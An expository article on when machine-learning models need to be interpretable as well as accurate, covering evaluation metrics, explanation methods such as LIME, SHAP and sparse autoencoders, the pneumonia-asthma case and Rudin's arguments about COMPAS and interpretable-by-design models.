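# When Interpretability Is Required Beyond Predictive Performance

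## Predictive performance and interpretability explained

A predictive model uses facts about a case to estimate something unknown, such as tomorrow's temperature or the chance that a tumour is malignant. In machine learning, a computer fits the model to past examples, and developers judge it mainly by how well it predicts examples not used in the fitting. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model produces its outputs. Deep neural networks, which pass their inputs through many layers of simple calculations, are among the most accurate models in use but are very hard to interpret.

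A classifier that scores higher on test data can do worse on new data, as *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) shows. Its authors trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism in an old collection of newsgroup posts, and it got 94.0% of unseen messages right. A second version, trained after they had removed many of the words that would not carry over to other texts, got only 88.6% right. But on newly gathered web pages about the same subjects, 819 for each, the first classifier fell to 57.3%, not far above chance, and the second scored 69.0%. The first had relied on words like "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of the messages containing it were about atheism.

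Nobody could have learned this from the 94.0% score alone. An explanation of the classifier's predictions revealed it, but so did the classifier's score on the web pages. Much of the disagreement about interpretability is over whether a second score like this is available.

### What a score measures

Developers usually split their examples at random into training data, which they use to fit the model, and test data (or held-out data), which they use to score it. The split guards against memorisation. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) point out in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* that a look-up table of the training examples fits them perfectly but predicts nothing about any other case.

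A predictive performance metric is a number that depends only on a model's predictions and the true outcomes. The simplest is the error rate, the share of cases the model gets wrong. For quantities such as temperature, forecasters often use root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared error. Squaring gives large errors more weight than small ones, so errors of 1, 1 and 4 degrees produce a root mean square error of about 2.4 degrees, although their average is 2.

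Models that estimate the probability of an event need other measures. AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that the model gives a higher probability to a random case with the event than to a random case without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely the predicted probabilities match what happens. If a model is well calibrated, about a fifth of the patients given a 20% risk of having a disease should turn out to have it.

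A model can rank patients well by risk and still give them inaccurate probabilities. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) examined ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, on 894 women from a later period than the patients whose data were used to build it. The AUC was 0.91, but 23% more women had cancer than the model's probabilities implied. The researchers note that dividing every probability by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, even though a woman at extreme risk would then appear to need no advanced surgery.

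They also warn that good AUC and good calibration together do not show that a model should guide surgery, because missing a cancer and operating needlessly do different amounts of harm. They propose also measuring net benefit, which adds a point for each cancer the model catches and subtracts a fraction of a point for each false alarm, weighted to reflect those harms. If surgeons will accept nine needless advanced operations to treat one cancer properly, each false alarm subtracts a ninth of a point. Although ADNEX was miscalibrated, it had a higher net benefit than operating extensively on everyone or on no one, at every threshold that clinicians thought reasonable. In this case, a better metric made up for the gaps in a worse one without anyone having to look inside the model.

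Calculating net benefit requires only predictions, outcomes and a judgement about how serious each kind of error is. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, notes that the common metrics require only predictions and true labels, so anyone can compute them for any model, even one that nobody understands. Lipton infers that people who also ask for an interpretation must want something these metrics leave out. That seems right, but it doesn't establish whether an interpretation would give them what they want.

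A held-out score does not measure the effect of distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build and test a model and the conditions in which people use it. A random split cannot reveal this shift because the training and test data come from the same source. The move from newsgroup posts to web pages was one such shift.

The problem also arises among models trained on the same data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes ten models trained to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The models differed only in the random numbers that started the last stage of training. Two of them had almost identical calibration on each of the four camera types in the training data, but markedly different calibration on a fifth type that the training data lacked. The paper calls this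 underspecification, meaning that many different models get the same held-out score and the training procedure returns one of them more or less arbitrarily. It recommends more stress tests, which score a model on cases chosen for a purpose, such as images from a new camera, patients of one skin type, or pairs of sentences that differ in a single word. These tests work only if someone thinks to include the cases where the models differ.

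### What interpretability means

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain a system to a person or present it "in understandable terms". Interpretability therefore depends on the audience, since a diagram that satisfies an engineer may be useless to a patient. The definition applies to any kind of model and, taken literally, does not require the explanation to be accurate.

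Lipton complains that "interpretability" has no agreed technical meaning and that researchers use it for at least two things. The first is transparency, an understanding of the model's mechanism. This might mean that a person could work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time, that each part of the model has an intuitive meaning, or that mathematicians can prove how the training algorithm behaves. The second is post hoc explanation, in which a separate method produces an account of a trained model's behaviour. A linear model with thousands of inputs may be harder to follow than a compact neural network, even though linear models, which just multiply each input by a weight and add up the results, have a reputation for being easy to understand. Human experts fail all the tests of transparency and offer post hoc explanations instead.

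Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses the word more strictly. An interpretable model is "constrained in model form" so that it is useful to someone or respects what is known about its subject. For instance, a constraint might allow predicted risk only to rise as a certain input rises. Models of this sort are interpretable by design. Which constraints help depends on the domain, so Rudin thinks there can be no all-purpose definition. One of Rudin's examples predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. These rules are the entire model, and a reader can apply them by hand.

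The opposite of an interpretable model is a black box, a term Rudin uses for a model that is either too complicated for any human to follow or a trade secret. Publishing a secret formula would let people examine it, but publication would do little to make a network with billions of weights understandable.

Gambhir and colleagues, writing for physicists, distinguish the two terms differently. They use "interpretability" for a model's structure, meaning how it gets from inputs to outputs, and "explainability" for its scientific content, meaning whether its parts correspond to anything known about the world. Newton's law of gravitation would be just as interpretable if the gravitational constant had some other value. The standard formulas for how dark matter thins out from the centre of a galaxy's halo are also interpretable, since physicists know what each parameter does to the curve, but they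 cannot explain why the curve has that shape.

These definitions differ on whether a neural network with a post hoc explanation, a very common arrangement, is interpretable. It can qualify under Doshi-Velez and Kim's wording, and Lipton counts it as one of the things people mean by interpretability. Rudin does not accept it, largely because of doubts about faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. Rudin imagines a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history and does not use race. Because both inputs are correlated with race, a second model based on race could reproduce most of the predictions, leading to the explanation that a person is high-risk because they are black. That explanation would be false because the first model does not use race.

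Explanations also differ in scope. Doshi-Velez and Kim call an explanation global if it describes the general patterns a model follows, such as the main features that govern how galaxies form, and local if it gives the reasons for a single output, such as a loan refusal. Someone checking a lender for bias mostly needs global explanations, while the refused applicant needs a local one.

Explaining a model is different from explaining the world. Lipton observes that a linear model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or a negative weight, depending on whether the inputs also record old age, infancy and weak immunity. A positive weight means that the model assigns vaccinated people a higher risk, but it would be a serious mistake to conclude that the vaccine causes flu.

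### How the main explanation methods work

LIME, Shapley values and saliency maps are feature attribution methods, which score each input by its contribution to a prediction. Sparse autoencoders instead analyze a network's internal activity.

LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, explains a model's predictions without access to its internals. To explain why a classifier labelled a message "atheism", LIME makes thousands of copies of the message with words deleted at random, runs each copy through the classifier and records the resulting probability. It then fits a small linear model to those results, in which copies that resemble the original count for more. The explanation is the set of weights this model gives to a limited number of words, ten in many of the experiments. Formally, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where f is the original model,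 π is the weighting by closeness, L is the mismatch between f and g under that weighting, and Ω is a penalty for complexity.

For photographs, the program greys out patches instead of deleting words. The choice of unit limits what an explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that no selection of patches can explain why a model labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". Gambhir and colleagues add that the user chooses how to alter the copies and how quickly their weight falls with distance, and that either choice can change the explanation significantly.

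Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. In a predictive model, the inputs are the players and the prediction is the payoff. Suppose a model puts a patient's risk at 10% with neither of two factors, 20% with factor A alone, 16% with factor B alone and 40% with both. Together the factors add 30 percentage points, but how much each adds depends on which is included first. A factor's Shapley value is its average contribution over the possible orders.

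| Order | Points added by A | Points added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 10 (from 10% to 20%) | 20 (from 20% to 40%) |
| B first, then A | 24 (from 16% to 40%) | 6 (from 10% to 16%) |
| Average | 17 | 13 |

The starting 10% plus 17 points for A and 13 for B gives the 40% prediction. Alone, A adds 10 points and B adds 6. The other 14 arise only when both are present, and the method splits them equally. The final attributions don't show this interaction. A model in which A always added 17 points and B always added 13 would produce the same attributions, yet removing B would lower the patient's predicted risk by 13 points in that model and by 20 in the original.

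The same principle applies with more inputs. If k of the n inputs are in place, the contribution of the next one gets the weight k!(n − k − 1)!/n!, which is the share of all orderings in which exactly those k come before it. Twenty inputs have more than a million subsets, so software has to approximate the contributions. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the most widely used version. SHAP starts from the model's average prediction. Since most models cannot run with an input missing, it averages the model's output over the values that the missing inputs might take, often assuming that the inputs are independent.

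Lundberg and Lee also proved that, among methods that explain a prediction by adding up a credit for each input, only Shapley values meet three conditions: the credits sum to the prediction, an absent input gets no credit, and an input's credit never falls when the model changes so that that input's contribution stays the same or grows. The theorem establishes how to divide the credit but, as the two models with identical attributions suggest, not whether a user needs such a division.

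An image classifier computes a score for each class, such as "dog", and a saliency map shows how sensitive one of those scores is to a slight change in each pixel. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, calculated these sensitivities and displayed them as a picture that is brightest where the score is most sensitive. The sensitivities would equal the weights in a linear model, but in a deep network they are a linear approximation that holds only close to the image in question. Lipton warns that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map.

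Raw maps also tend to be noisy, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), which describes a common alternative called Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM measures sensitivity at a late layer of the network, where each channel is a coarse grid that responds to some pattern in the image. It averages the sensitivities within each channel to get one weight per channel, adds the weighted channels together and keeps only the positive part, which produces a blurry heat map over the image.

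Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons are hard to interpret. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which applies the method, explains that a neuron often fires on seemingly unrelated inputs. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the internal activity of the network they want to understand. Its encoder turns that activity into a much longer list of numbers, called features, and its decoder tries to rebuild the original activity from the list. Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the total activity of the features. The penalty drives most features to zero, so only a few are active at once.

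*Position* (2025), a paper in favour of the method, calls a feature interpretable when its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. The training objective rewards only accurate reconstruction and few active features, so researchers have to check afterwards whether the features mean anything to a person.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's language model. Their largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active on any one token (a word or piece of a word). One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. To check their labels for what features represented, the researchers had another model rate how well each label fitted the text that activated the feature.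 They also altered features to see whether Sonnet's output changed to match the labels.

Templeton and colleagues described the model's activity only partially. The rebuilt activity accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the original, so up to 35% could be missing, and about 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. They also say that they lack rigorous methods for judging whether the features are faithful to the model's computation.

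### Four views on when a score is enough

Most positions on when a model must be interpretable as well as accurate fall under four views. Doshi-Velez and Kim hold that explanations are necessary where people cannot fully specify what they want from a system, a gap they call incompleteness. Rudin holds that high-stakes decisions call for models that are interpretable by design, and that explaining a black box afterwards is no substitute. Others reply that people are justified in relying on a model with a strong enough record under the relevant conditions, whether or not anyone understands how it works. The fourth view is that anyone seriously affected by an automated decision is owed reasons they can examine and contest, however accurate the model may be.

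## The view that explanations are needed when the goal cannot be fully specified

Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that some systems need explanations but many do not, such as ad servers, machines that sort mail by postal code and systems that keep aircraft from colliding. They hold that a system needs no explanation if bad results do no significant harm, or if people have studied the problem well and validated the system in real use, so that they trust it even though it sometimes errs. Ad servers presumably meet the first condition, while collision avoidance systems have to meet the second because their failures can kill people. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore do not think that high stakes alone create a need for explanations, and in that respect they demand less than Rudin does.

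The first condition may not hold for long. *When do we need interpretability?* (Peng, 2017) gives film recommendations as an example where users care only whether they like the result. But Peng adds that the system's owners can very quickly need to know how it works when something goes wrong and they have to fix it.

### From an incomplete goal to a need for explanation

The argument is that developers can optimise and test a model only against goals they have written down in a form a computer can score, and for some problems they cannot write down everything they want. A model may then score well and still fail in some respect that the score leaves out, and more testing against the same score will not reveal the failure. People who can see the reasoning behind the outputs, however, can compare it with what they know and care about, including things they never thought to write down. Doshi-Velez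 and Kim's conclusion is milder than their talk of a "need" suggests, since they describe explanations as one way among others to make the effects of an incompletely specified goal visible.

Incompleteness is different from uncertainty. Their example of uncertainty is an estimate of a missile's position that combines several sources. The estimate may be rough, but engineers can calculate how rough it is and allow for that. Small data sets and limited sensors also cause uncertainty of this kind. Incompleteness produces a bias that nobody has measured, and error bars calculated from the same data will not include it.

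They describe five situations in which the gap appears. In science the goal is knowledge, which nobody can fully define. In an example from Peng, a researcher studying air pollution and lung cancer wants to learn how the two are related, which accurate predictions alone would not show. In safety the goal may be clear but the possible failures are not, because nobody can list every situation a partly self-driving car might meet, let alone test them all. In ethics, a lender may want a fair model for approving loans without being able to say exactly what fairness requires. Even if the lender explicitly protects certain groups, the model may still have a bias the lender never considered. Researchers who built word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, unintentionally encoded gender stereotypes and discovered them only afterwards.

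The fourth situation is a mismatched objective, where the model optimises a stand-in for the real goal. A clinical system might choose treatments that control cholesterol without considering whether patients will stick to them. In the fifth, two well-defined goals compete, such as privacy and accuracy, and people have to decide case by case because they do not fully know how the two trade off. This last situation seems the weakest of the five. If developers can measure both quantities, they can plot one against the other and see how much of one they would give up for more of the other, and it is not obvious what an explanation of the model's workings would add.

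Lipton similarly argues that people ask for interpretations when a model's formal objective, usually its performance on a test set, differs from what matters when the model is used. A company that uses an algorithm to select job applicants wants productive employees, but it also wants to act ethically and legally, and it cannot easily turn ethics or law into a number to maximise. The mismatch may also come from distribution shift, which decisions based on the model can cause. In *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, Lipton (2017) complains that researchers routinely propose interpretable methods without asking what purpose the interpretability would serve.

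### The pneumonia study

The best-known example of such a gap comes from medicine. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) describes a mid-1990s project in which several institutions tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Doctors would admit the high-risk patients and treat the rest at home, which is cheaper and, for low-risk patients, safer than a hospital stay.

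The project chose its metrics with some care. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) compared eight methods in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, fitting each to 9,847 hospital patients and testing it on another 4,352. Their main measure was how often a model wrongly predicted survival as the share of patients it labelled as survivors varied. They chose it because it bears on whether to treat someone in hospital or at home. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) warned in *The use of misclassification costs to learn rule based decision support models* that the most accurate model may not have the sensitivity (the share of deaths it catches) or the specificity (the share of survivors it correctly clears) that doctors require. The team had noticed these gaps between what a metric measured and what the models were for, and could quantify them.

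Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one of the project's data sets, a network reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total to a probability. On another, the network's AUC was about 0.02 higher. A less accurate method produced rules that people could read, including one that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of death than pneumonia patients in general.

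Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls asking the project's doctors about this rule. They considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia but thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma watch their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals often sent them straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The doctors had to infer this from their knowledge of hospitals, because the 46 facts recorded about each patient did not include the treatment that followed.

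The researchers were sure that the neural network had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining the network without asthmatic patients. But they could not tell what else the network had learned, and this worried them. If pregnant women also received unusually intensive care, for instance, the network might treat pregnancy as protective and recommend sending them home. So the team chose logistic regression. That model had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could correct it by changing a single weight.

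Two decades later Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the data sets, which covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died. They used a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions, which has the form

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

The log-odds is the logarithm of the chance of death divided by the chance of survival, and β₀ sets the baseline. Each fⱼ is a graph of how one input changes the risk, and it can be a curve, unlike the straight line that a weight in logistic regression gives. The graph for age is flat up to 50, climbs steeply from 66 and levels off after 90. Each fᵢⱼ is a heat map for a pair of inputs. The model has 46 graphs and 10 heat maps, and the fitting procedure picked the 10 pairs from 1,035 possible ones. To work out a prediction, a reader looks up the patient's values and adds the results. A fever above 41.5°C adds a point or more to the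 log-odds, and one point raises a 10% risk of death to about 23%.

The additive model had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. Random forests and boosted trees, which are much harder to interpret, reached 0.846 and 0.849. The neural network of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these patients, so it was probably at most slightly better than the additive model. *Stop comparing spells* (2026) cites the study as an argument for using interpretable models even when they perform somewhat worse, but that describes the decision made in the 1990s better than the 2015 results.

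The graph for asthma showed the old pattern, with asthma lowering the predicted risk. An expert can delete that term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Every term averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one does not shift the predictions overall. Caruana advises against removing the asthma column before training, though that seems simpler. A likely reason is that other inputs can stand in for a missing one, and the model's 46 inputs included wheezing.

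The additive model also assigned a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease and to those with a history of chest pain. The 1990s team had noticed neither pattern. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, early and intensive care, and would edit or remove both terms if further investigation confirmed it. These unnoticed patterns are the best evidence in this case for the incompleteness argument. Caruana believes that the neural network had also learned the chest-pain pattern, along with a similar one for heart disease. If so, fixing the network's one known fault would have left at least two others.

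### Why the test set favoured the rule

A test set from the same hospitals could not have revealed the problem, because the asthmatic patients in it had received the same intensive care. The model was trained and tested on P(death | findings, usual care), the probability of death given a patient's findings and the care such patients usually get. A doctor deciding whether to send someone home needs P(death | findings, care at home).

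As an invented example, suppose that 6% of asthmatic patients die under the usual care and 25% would die at home. On the test set, a model that gives each of them a 6% risk has an average squared error of 0.056. A model that gives them 25%, the right figure for deciding whether to send them home, has an average squared error of 0.093 and looks much worse. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) describes the model as "rewarded with high accuracy on test set" for such patterns. Data from more patients would only make the 6% estimate more precise, which is why the problem counts as incompleteness rather than uncertainty.

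Lipton points out that using the model would also have made it less accurate, because asthmatic patients would have lost the intensive care that kept their death rate low.

Readable models had this problem too. The rules, the logistic regression and the additive model all learned that asthma lowers the risk, and their readability only made the pattern easier to find. Lipton notes that linear models in general cannot distinguish essential correlations from spurious ones.

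### Was interpretability what the case lacked?

People who think tested reliability is enough read the case differently. In their view, the model correctly estimated the risk of death under standard care, because asthmatic patients who received that care did die less often. The error was planning to use that estimate to decide who should get hospital care. The data could not settle that question for many other patients either, since everyone's outcome depends partly on treatment. With full treatment records, even a simple model would have learned that asthma is dangerous without intensive care. The original model could still properly be used to find groups who often die despite standard care and might benefit from more. On this reading, the remedy is to validate a model for one particular decision and use it only for that decision.

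Caruana accepts much of this. An insurer setting money aside for future claims would want a model in which asthma lowers the risk of death, and Caruana writes that whether a model is correct depends on what people will use it for. But Caruana concludes that people must therefore be able to see what a model has learned, so they can judge whether it suits the purpose.

The reply seems to locate the fault correctly. Anyone who asked how hospitals had treated these patients could have predicted the problem without looking at a model. But by Caruana's account, the team found it by reading a rule, even though the project included doctors and had chosen its main metric with the decision between hospital and home in mind.

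Validating the model for that decision would also have been difficult. The project planned a clinical trial, but the researchers feared that the neural network would harm patients during it. Caruana and colleagues add that it is usually unethical to alter or randomise patients' care just to collect unbiased data. Records of people whom doctors had already treated at home are a partial substitute. *A prediction rule to identify low-risk patients with community-acquired pneumonia* (1997) derived a rule for sorting patients into five risk classes from 14,199 inpatients, then checked it on 38,039 other inpatients and on a group of 2,287 that included outpatients. But doctors had presumably judged those outpatients fit to stay at home, so their outcomes are weak evidence of what would happen to patients whom doctors would have been afraid to send home.

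The reply also shows how little the editing achieved. If treatment affected everyone's outcome, it may have distorted any of the graphs, not only the three that looked strange. Cancer raises the risk of death in the additive model, as a doctor would expect. If cancer patients also received more intensive care than others, the graph understates the danger of sending them home, but its shape would give a doctor no reason to suspect the error. Even the corrected asthma term rests on an expert's judgement, since data from hospital patients can't show how asthmatic patients would fare at home. Caruana and colleagues themselves warn that people are tempted to mistake a readable model's correlations for causes.

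### Pursuing the underlying aims directly

Krishnan (2020) objects more generally in *Against Interpretability* that people who demand interpretability often want something else, such as a justification for a decision or an assurance that it does not discriminate, which they may be able to get in other ways. Insisting on interpretability mistakes one possible solution for the problem. An account of how a network works may not even be the kind of thing they want. According to Pedeferri's (2021) summary of the paper, Krishnan compares it to asking people why they gave an answer and being told how their neurons fired.

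Doshi-Velez and Kim supply some evidence for this objection, noting that researchers in fairness and privacy wrote formal definitions of what they wanted and then made rapid progress "without the need for interpretability". *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2023) mentions three such definitions of fairness. Independence requires a model to make favourable predictions at the same rate in every group. Separation requires equal error rates across groups among people with the same true outcome. Sufficiency requires that a given prediction come true equally often in every group. An auditor can check all three using only predictions, outcomes and group membership. Reading the model shows how it combines its inputs, but the same paper concludes that this is not enough to certify that the model is fair, and that interpretability provides "clarity,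 not a guarantee".

Krishnan appears to be right where people agree on a definition. But someone has to choose among the three definitions, and a lender may reasonably think that none of them captures everything it means by fairness. An auditor also can't apply them to a group that nobody thought to record.

Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, think Krishnan's conclusion is too quick, though Krishnan does not claim to have made a decisive case for giving up the concept of interpretability. They suggest that interpretability may be a useful means to many ends, as money is. They don't develop the comparison, but it fits the pneumonia study fairly well. People keep money partly because they do not know what they will need to buy, and the researchers similarly did not know which faults they would need to find. To pursue patient safety directly, they would have had to ask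 how the model treated asthmatic patients who might be sent home, and they had no particular reason to ask that until they saw the rule.

When nobody can formally define the goal, explanations are useful mainly for discovering what the existing objective omits. Once people have found a fault, they can often test for it. A hospital that knew about the asthma rule could require that asthma never lower a patient's predicted risk. It could check a black box by changing only the asthma entry in many patients' records and comparing the outputs, without understanding the model. But the test would cover only asthma, and someone would still have to find the pattern for chest pain.

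Stress tests, small trials and monitoring after a system goes into use may also find such faults, and the incompleteness argument does not show that explanations do it better. Explanations also require a reader who already knows a good deal about the subject. The doctors questioned the asthma rule because they knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. In a field without that kind of knowledge, people might have mistaken the same rule for a discovery.

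## The view that high-stakes decisions need models interpretable by design

Rudin asks for more than Doshi-Velez and Kim. Rudin argues that when a prediction can deprive people of their liberty or harm their health, developers should build a model that people can follow, instead of training a black box and explaining it afterwards. The pneumonia team did roughly this in the 1990s when it chose logistic regression, but it gave up some accuracy. Rudin thinks developers rarely have to, and calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. If that is right, there is little reason to use a black box; otherwise, someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a model that people can follow.

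### What a readable model offers

Rudin points out that a post hoc explanation can't match a black box perfectly, because if it did, people could use the explanation and discard the black box. The explanation must therefore be wrong about some cases, and the user doesn't know which. An interpretable model avoids this problem because the steps people read are the ones that produce the prediction.

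Readable models should also be easier to repair. When a black box gives a strange result, its developers have to troubleshoot both the model and the explanation. With logistic regression, the pneumonia team could correct the asthma pattern by changing one weight.

Decision-makers also have information that a model does not. American courts use COMPAS, a commercial score, in bail and parole decisions to estimate how likely someone is to be arrested again. The score does not account for the seriousness of the current offence, so judges have to combine it with the score themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know it is left out. Rudin's alternative is a points system that fits on a card. One example adds a point for each of four facts about a person's age and past arrests, such as being 18 to 24 at release, and subtracts a point for being 40 or older. A total of 1 means a 50% risk of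 arrest within three years, and a total of 2 means 73.1%.

A judge who reads the card can see that the current charge is missing, but not how many points a serious charge should add. Someone would have to find that out from data, because it depends on how much the charge adds to a prediction based on the person's age and record.

### COMPAS and the three-rule model

COMPAS calculates its score from more than 130 facts about a person, and its vendor keeps the formula secret. Rudin compares it with the three-rule model described earlier, which uses only age, sex and prior offences. That model came from a program called CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists), which searches for the list of rules that minimises

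(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

The user chooses λ, the penalty for each extra rule. If λ is 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only when that rule cuts the training error by at least one percentage point. CORELS can prove that no other rule list has a lower sum of training error and penalties, and it finished in under a minute on these data from Broward County, Florida.

Rudin reports that the rules and COMPAS are equally accurate on the Broward County data, with similar rates of false alarms and missed arrests. This suggests that COMPAS gains nothing from its 120 or more extra inputs. But Rudin gives no percentages for either model, so the comparison doesn't establish that either is accurate enough to justify keeping someone in jail.

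The extra inputs also create more chances for clerical error. If staff mistype each item 1% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error among 130 items is

1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73.

For the rule model's three inputs, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. These figures overstate the difference in wrong decisions, because one mistake among 130 items may barely change the score, while one wrong digit in the number of prior offences can reverse the three-rule prediction. If the Broward County scores were ordinary ones that included typing errors, the accuracy comparison already reflects the effect of those errors. The remaining harm is to individuals, because two people with identical histories can get different scores and neither can check the calculation. Rudin cites cases in which typing errors affected bail decisions.

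COMPAS is better evidence against secrecy than against complexity. Rudin notes that experts designed it by hand, without machine learning, and that its documentation suggests people could interpret the model if the vendor published it. Typing errors would be just as likely with a published formula that had 130 inputs, but a defendant's lawyer could find them.

Rudin thinks commercial incentives explain why courts still buy such products. Companies can't charge much for a three-rule model, and a company that sells a complicated score doesn't bear the harm when an error lengthens someone's prison sentence. In another of Rudin's examples, Google displayed air quality estimates from a company called BreezoMeter during the 2018 California wildfires. The estimates showed good air quality while people were finding ash on their cars, and outsiders had no way to learn why. They noticed the error without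 seeing inside BreezoMeter's model, by comparing its estimates with those of other models.

### Why an accurate simple model might exist

Rudin has a general argument for expecting examples like CORELS elsewhere. Suppose f* is the most accurate model anyone has found for some data, perhaps a set of boosted trees. The Rashomon set is every model that is nearly as good:

R(ε) = { f : error(f) ≤ error(f*) + ε },

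where ε is the loss of accuracy that people will tolerate. The name comes from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. With limited data, many models that work quite differently may fall in this set. The larger and more varied it is, the more likely it is to contain one that people can read.

Rudin sees the existence of equally accurate models as an opportunity, because an expert can pick one that makes sense. D'Amour and colleagues drew a warning from much the same fact, since their ten eye-disease models had matching held-out scores but behaved differently on a new camera.

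The argument requires that many models predict about equally well on the available data. On 1,000 test cases, a model that is right 90% of the time has a sampling error of about one percentage point, so many rivals may be impossible to tell apart from it. On 100,000 cases the error is about a tenth of a point, and fewer rivals remain. The set of indistinguishable models must also contain functions that a simple model can approximate, and somebody must be able to find that simple model, which is often a very hard computation. Rudin states the argument as a conjecture, with words like "probably" and "I suspect".

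Rudin's evidence for large Rashomon sets is that very different algorithms often perform about equally well on the same data, but this doesn't guarantee that a set contains a simple model. *XNNTab* (2025) compares six methods on seven tabular datasets using macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms and counts every class equally. On one dataset, three black boxes scored 0.596, 0.632 and 0.638, while a decision tree scored 0.448 and logistic regression 0.224. The paper's own method, which it classes as fully interpretable, scored 0.634. But that method is a neural network with a sparse autoencoder, which is much more complex than a set of rules that fits on a card.

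### What interpretability costs on tables of data

In *The Price of Interpretability*, Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019) measure the accuracy lost as a model is made more interpretable. They set a limit on the model's complexity, such as the number of splits in a decision tree, find the most accurate model within that limit, and repeat this for other limits. The loss depends on how complexity is measured, so there is no single figure for a given dataset.

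In Rudin's experience, interpretable models lose almost no accuracy when each column of a table is meaningful. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the data included free-text repair tickets and accounting records for cables dating back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. The team gained much more by reading its models, noticing mistakes in the data and rebuilding the inputs, and its most accurate predictors were sparse models (models with few inputs). This is a good reason to use interpretable models while preparing data, but it is weaker evidence about which model to use at the end, since a black box could also have learned from the cleaned data.

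A 2018 contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO supports the same conclusion. The organisers told entrants to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it, but Rudin reports that interpretable models did just as well. An additive model, the type Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia, won one of the prizes.

Broader comparisons mostly find a small loss of performance that varies by data set. A researcher writing for INSEAD Knowledge describes a test on nearly 100 data sets in which a more explainable model lost no accuracy on almost 70% of them and some on the rest. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2026) also disputes a general trade-off, after comparing additive models with common black boxes. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews a comparison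 on 16 bio-pharmaceutical tasks, where random forests beat the main readable method by an average of less than 5% in accuracy and less than 0.1 in AUC. The review calls this loss limited, but an AUC gap near 0.1 would be as large as the one between the neural network and logistic regression in the 1990s pneumonia project.

How well an interpretable model predicts depends on which kind is used. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 tabular datasets. Explainable boosting machines (EBMs), which are additive models built from many small trees, were best at predicting quantities, while plain linear models ranked near the bottom. EBMs also had a slight lead at choosing between two classes, but most of the other methods were hard to rank. The study didn't include a black box, so it can't show how much accuracy, if any,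 is lost by using an interpretable model. It does show that a black box beating linear regression is weak evidence that it would beat other interpretable models. Some of the simplest models also took much longer to train, because it is hard to find a very small model that is still accurate.

Rudin complains that published comparisons favour complicated methods because researchers tune their own method carefully and its rivals carelessly. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) partly guarded against this. They tested 16 models on 51 carefully chosen tables, tried up to 200 settings for each model, and used a range of settings for the EBM supplied by its developers. They reported the results as Elo ratings, as in chess, where a 400-point lead means ten expected wins for every loss. LightGBM, which builds boosted trees, finished among the top three models, ahead of the EBM.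 However, Elo ratings count wins regardless of their size, so a model could earn a large lead from differences too small to affect any decision. The researchers also left out tables where conditions change between training and use, which is where seeing what a model has learned might help most.

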